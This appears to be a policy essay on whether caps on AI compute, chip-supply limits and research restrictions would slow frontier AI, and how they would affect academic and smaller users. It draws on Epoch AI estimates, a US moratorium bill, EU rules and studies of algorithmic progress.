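Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the total. Adding Anthropic and xAI brings the share to 20% to 30%. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably had another 15% or so of the total, so the five together probably had less than half. The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain because both companies also use many chips for other things.

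The rest went to recommender systems, smaller language-model companies, people running open models, and work on video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown. Academic research is probably a tiny part of the remainder. Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the strongest clusters in academia, with roughly 1,100 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). If those were all H100s, a thousand such clusters would make up about 7% of the higher estimate of world supply.

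A general chip shortage would affect some users more than others. Suppose the five frontier companies have 45% of 16 million chips, and a limit removes a third of the total. If the five can pay enough to keep all of theirs, everyone else drops from 8.8 million chips to about 3.5 million, a loss of about 60%. This is an extreme case, but a supply limit meant to slow frontier AI could easily hit other users first.

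OpenAI's computing power, however, has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's has been growing about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic now have 20% of the total between them and keep growing at those relative rates, they would have about 80% within five years. A limit on total supply would then apply mostly to those two companies, though it would still cover everyone using the remaining 20%.

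### The data centre moratorium bill

Senator Sanders introduced a bill of this kind on 25 March 2026, six months before the bill on superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws to review AI products before release, protect workers and keep data centres from raising electricity bills.

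The bill contains no FLOP figure. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so at the same ratio 20 megawatts would power about 18,000 H100-equivalents.

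Harvard's 1,100 GPUs need far less power than that, so the bill would cover the cluster only if a court decided that it runs AI "at scale". The power test, however, can cover too much, because it applies whatever the computer is used for. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so under the bill's wording the government couldn't upgrade it even if nobody ever trained an AI model on it.

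Existing data centres could keep running, so nobody would lose chips immediately. Users would lose out later, as demand grew and owners couldn't replace old chips with better ones. A hospital or a weather service that rents from a large data centre would then compete with OpenAI for a fixed American supply.

Another section of the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that would meet all the bill's conditions. So the bill could restrict German cloud providers as much as Chinese ones, along with the laboratories that rent from them.

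### Chips that a limit might free

Someone who favours limits on the largest companies could reply that these limits would help everybody else, because each chip OpenAI doesn't rent is available to another customer. The argument is attractive because one per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 15 clusters the size of the Kempner Institute's.

Prices give the reply some support. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year, most likely because of OpenAI and Anthropic. After the US moved against Chinese renters, prices fell. The Business Times reports that the price of an hour on a B300 dropped from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, and that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

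A 7% fall saves a group about $1,500 a month on four B300s. The fall may have had other causes, since the rule had been in force for only five days. If the American clients turn out to be the largest AI companies, small users will gain very little from the chips that Chinese companies gave up.

Under a cap on the size of training runs, a company could still keep its chips and use them to serve customers. A limit on how many chips one company may hold would free more chips for others. Even then, academics with no budget for renting would gain only if chips also became cheaper to buy.

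Small users' benefit from cheaper chips could disappear over several years. Companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, largely because they expect demand for frontier models. If a limit removes much of that demand, small users may find cheap chips for a year or two, but manufacturers will then make fewer. Chip performance per dollar, which has improved by about 30% a year, might also improve more slowly without the biggest customers.

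### Models that somebody else trained

Most papers on foundation models are about running or adapting a model, and few are about pretraining one. Hao and colleagues find that researchers used Meta's Llama models most often, followed by OpenAI's GPT models. About 86% of the papers were on language, so the ranking may differ in vision or biology.

Meta has released Llama's parameters, so a laboratory with a copy can fine-tune the model, study its internals and repeat an experiment ten years later. Most GPT models, by contrast, run only on computers belonging to OpenAI or its partners. OpenAI can withdraw a model at any time, leaving researchers who relied on it unable to repeat their work.

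A cap on training runs would leave existing models of both kinds in place and stop only new ones above the limit. These are some well-known open models and what would have happened to each under two possible caps, taking 15 trillion tokens for the two smaller Llamas:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10^23 | Allowed | Allowed |
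| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Prohibited | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10^24 | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The difference between the two caps is large for an ordinary academic group. A group with four A100s has a total of up to 320 gigabytes of GPU memory. At 16-bit precision, it can run Llama 3.1 70B, which needs about 140 gigabytes, but not the 405B version, which needs about 810. A cap of 10^25 would mostly have denied the group a model too big for its machines, while a cap of 10^24 would have taken away the best models it could use.

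Small models also get some of their ability from large ones. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model was trained on answers from a much bigger model, and developers of small open models now routinely train this way. A cap of 10^25 FLOP could therefore make the next small models worse, even though training them would remain legal.

A cap on training compute would not harm smaller projects at first, but the harm would grow over time. A month after the cap took effect, every group would still have the models it had before. Five years later, an old Llama model might still be enough for a researcher studying how a network represents grammar. But a group that tests whether current models give safe medical advice would have fewer new models to test, and a robotics group might be waiting for a better planner that no company could train.

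Chip controls can delay releases in the same way. Moonshot and Z.AI have released the parameters of many of their models, which researchers outside China use. If the remote-access rule delays those companies by six months, an American laboratory that builds on their models also waits six months.

Limits on post-training matter less to academics. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP would let a group fine-tune all of a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens, which would take over six years on four A100s. Companies that turn base models into good assistants or robot controllers could reach the limit much sooner, and smaller groups would then go without the models those companies would have released.

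### When a modified model brings duties

Current law doesn't stop anyone from adapting a released model, but it can make them responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a group becomes responsible if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the group can't find out or estimate the original figure, which is common, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

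The Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose only above 10^23 FLOP, so the smallest modification likely to bring duties uses about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of that threshold. This is roughly 73,000 A100-hours, or two months on 16 H100s. It is over six times the upper estimate for a typical foundation-model project, but a few well-equipped university groups could exceed that amount if they spent months on a single run.

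For an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties would then cover only the modification. The group would add to the existing documentation, for example by describing its new training data. It would not have to explain how Meta or DeepSeek trained the original. A group that modified a systemic-risk model past the one-third mark would take on the much heavier duties for such models. Reaching that mark with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a new systemic-risk model.

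## Whether small-scale research can replace large training runs

Limits on training compute leave most AI research legal, including research on getting better models out of less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a roughly threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If that continues, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about two years, and the MIRI draft's cap would no longer prevent it.

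If small experiments can keep that up, Musser is right that limiting compute gives little control over AI, even at the frontier. Supporters of a narrow threshold would have to keep lowering it until it covered the researchers they wanted to exempt. Castro would have less reason to fear a cap, because medicine and science would still get better models, but later. The methods also spread. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if many developers can easily copy an innovation, one lab's breakthrough soon lets others catch up.

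### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by MIRI researcher Peter Barnett, estimates how much compute such methods take to develop. It covers 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers published a lot of detail. The innovations include network designs, ways of splitting text into tokens, and techniques for spreading a training run over many chips. For each one, Barnett added up the estimated FLOP for every model trained in the paper that introduced it, including comparison runs. Where possible, Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips used.

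Counting from Barnett's list gives these totals:

| Total FLOP in the original paper | Innovations at or below it |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 | 36 of 36 |

Nine of the 36 took almost no compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so a few steps on the right hardware are enough to test them.

Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if researchers could have used no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2. The same was true if they could have used no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would not have stopped any of the 36. The one that used the most compute, a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments.

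The transformer shows how the estimates work. The 2017 paper describes two main translation models. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, give 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the smaller and 2.3 × 10^19 for the larger. Adding the variants that the researchers trained for comparison, Barnett gets 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The researchers used one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which have a combined top speed of about 8.5 × 10^13 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation:

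4 × 10^19 ÷ (8.5 × 10^13 × 0.4) ≈ 1.2 million seconds, or two weeks

Four A100s, the typical academic's equipment, would need less than a day. The training compute is 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval and 1/25,000 of its cap. The draft's hardware rule would not have applied either, since the eight P100s were about 0.5% as fast as 16 H100s.

The transformer is an old example, though, and research now takes more compute. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. Only one of the list's eight innovations from 2024 took less than 10^22 FLOP, so the finding that half would still have been possible under a very strict cap depends on older papers. If the trends continue, Barnett expects that by 2028 the median innovation, excluding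 those that take negligible compute, will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

Researchers may be using more compute simply because they have more. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. On the other hand, papers leave out failed experiments, and the list leaves out whatever companies keep secret. Even if the true totals were ten times higher, 29 of the 36 would stay within 10^24 FLOP. These totals also combine all the experiments, whereas the MIRI cap applies to single runs.

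The hardware result is less certain. Barnett has chip speeds for only 23 innovations. Of the 13 without them, 10 took more than 10^22 FLOP, so their developers probably had a lot of chips. But most of the innovations that a hardware cap would clearly have stopped are techniques for training on large clusters, which would be of little use to people barred from having one.

### Whether small results hold for large models

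A method that works on a small model may not help a large one. Sanderson and colleagues call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with a lot of compute. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. A gain of 2 means the model needs half the compute, and a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

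The researchers tested five methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. Layer normalization keeps a network's signals within a steady range. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes how far apart tokens are. FlashAttention arranges the transformer's main calculation to suit the chip's memory. The researchers expected these three methods to be compute-independent and the other two, which simplify the transformer's main calculation, to be compute-dependent.

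| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time by a third, but it does not save FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models would keep improving even if nobody could get more compute, but that the biggest gains depend on compute. From published results, they estimate that the transformer's gain was a factor of 20 to 50, compared with about 1.7 each for layer normalization and RoPE.

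The experiment supports the first conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is odd for compute-independent methods. Two sizes are also too few to tell whether the gain would have kept falling. The sparse attention figures are also inconsistent. The larger model reached a lower error with sparse attention than without it, so the paper's formula should give a gain above 1, not 0.96.

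*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) also found that gains shrink as models grow. It compared ten optimizers, which are rules for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that progress needs scale. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from a small transformer, or replaced it with an LSTM, the older design that transformers displaced, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested brought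 the total to less than 100-fold.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The older rule was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small. The experiments that corrected it took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Barnett's list.

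The transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its value came later, from training runs too large for the eight chips its inventors used. The benefits of a good idea can also be hard to see in small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Its benefits weren't obvious on the small models of 2019, but it became important as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

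How much this result applies to a cap depends on where the cap is set. The MIRI draft would allow approved runs up to 10^24 FLOP, about 77 times the 2023 budget in their calculation, so all the gains they found could still have been achieved under it. Their result matters more for an academic with four GPUs, who gets much less out of new algorithms than a large company does. The result is also a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

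### Experiments and final runs

Companies with the most chips don't spend most of them on the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the share of three companies' research and development compute that went into final training runs:

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
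| MiniMax (late 2024 to 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably have a larger share of the FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

A limit on the size of single runs would leave most of this work legal and still allow fairly large experiments. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, a 10^24 FLOP run on H100s at 40% utilisation would cost between $1 million and $2 million. OpenAI's spending outside final runs in 2024 could have paid for at least 2,000 such runs. Some of its experiments were no doubt larger than 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level would have forced the company to shrink or drop them.

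A limit on the supply of chips is different, because it reduces experiments and final runs alike.

### How less compute slows the search

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate what happens if compute grows more slowly. They start from a measure by the evaluation group METR: the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, it depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms, A. Algorithms improve according to this equation, where E is the compute used for experiments:

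dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Eventually, algorithm quality (A) grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute (E), so if experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast. When Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028, the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033.

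The equation has no term for researchers. It assumes that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so AI systems can't speed up the search by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and say they chose it partly to keep the model simple. They checked the model against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the length of tasks the models could complete rose consistently with training compute. This check did not test whether experiments drive the discovery of better algorithms.

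In the model, a cap on training runs also slows progress much less than a shortage of chips does. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms add another 3.5-fold, which is the paper's estimate. A cap that stops the largest runs from growing but leaves experiments alone removes a little over half of the combined growth. If a limit on chips stops both the largest runs and the experiments from growing, progress eventually slows almost to nothing.

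Whether researchers can make up for missing compute is an open question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as wages and chip prices changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which is above 1 when one can readily replace the other and close to 0 when a company needs both. A simple model gave 2.58, but the estimate fell to about zero when they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support.

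Neither number deserves much confidence, because there are only 27 yearly observations and the data involve a lot of guesswork. One assumption, for example, is that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. The second model has a surprising implication for caps. If the number of experiments close to the size of the largest run is what matters, a cap lets the same chips run many more of them, because it makes the largest run smaller.

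### AI systems that run experiments

AI systems now do some of this research, and they have become better at it very quickly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked 20 models and 24 human experts to improve a result on an open-ended AI research task, such as choosing pretraining data, with 40 hours on a single H100. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. At 40% utilisation, 40 hours is about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly more than the transformer paper used and far below any proposed cap.

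The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each task, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. It needed about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, the same results on these tasks would take one-sixteenth of the compute, enough to offset a very large cut in experimental compute.

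That is a strong reason to doubt models in which only compute matters. But TasteVal's tasks are easier to check than most frontier research. An earlier model's efficiency fell by about half when the scoring function was removed from four tasks, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models' final scores have also improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months. And a task that fits on one H100 can't show whether a method would still work in a model a thousand times larger, the problem Gundlach and colleagues describe.

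Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the models' 540 final submissions, but every component already existed in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the lack of new ideas may reflect the tasks and the 40-hour limit more than a weakness of AI. Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill that TasteVal doesn't measure, and it is hard to score. For example, Anthropic describes a benchmark of 92 comparisons between AI safety proposals, and human researchers agree with its preferred answers only an estimated 77% of the time.

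AI systems that do research also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running them and the compute for experiments as separate possible bottlenecks. A chip shortage could therefore reduce both the number of experiments and the number of AI systems designing them, while a cap on the size of training runs would reduce neither.

### Restricting the research itself

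Someone who wants a cap to last could make it much tighter. Barnett gives the example of a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month for each researcher or developer, which four A100s running all month at 40% utilisation would exceed. A budget small enough to rule out much algorithmic research would therefore also restrict an ordinary academic group, whatever it was working on. Even so, half of the 36 innovations used no more compute than this budget allows in one month.

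Some proposals therefore restrict the research directly, as Article VIII of the MIRI draft does. Barnett writes that compute caps probably need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks. Sanderson and colleagues want governments to understand and perhaps guide algorithmic research, but note that few do so now and that the political and practical obstacles are large.

Restrictions on research into more efficient training would affect people whom a compute cap would not. Seven of the 36 innovations came from academia, and six of those took less than 10^21 FLOP. One is RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalization from a British university, which took about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or three days on four A100s. Its inventors could have continued their work under a cap alone, but with a ban on such research they might have needed permission to run the experiments or publish the results,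 even if they had meant the method for translation or protein models.

Exempting small experiments would also exempt much of what the ban is meant to stop. If the law had restricted only projects using more than 10^22 FLOP, two-thirds of the innovations on Barnett's list, including the transformer, would have been exempt.

AI systems that do research make enforcement even harder, because the MIRI draft's verification plan depends on few people having the necessary skills. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the H100, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. If models like this can find better training methods, a ban would have to cover anyone who can rent one chip and a good model, or require the companies that supply the models to refuse to help.
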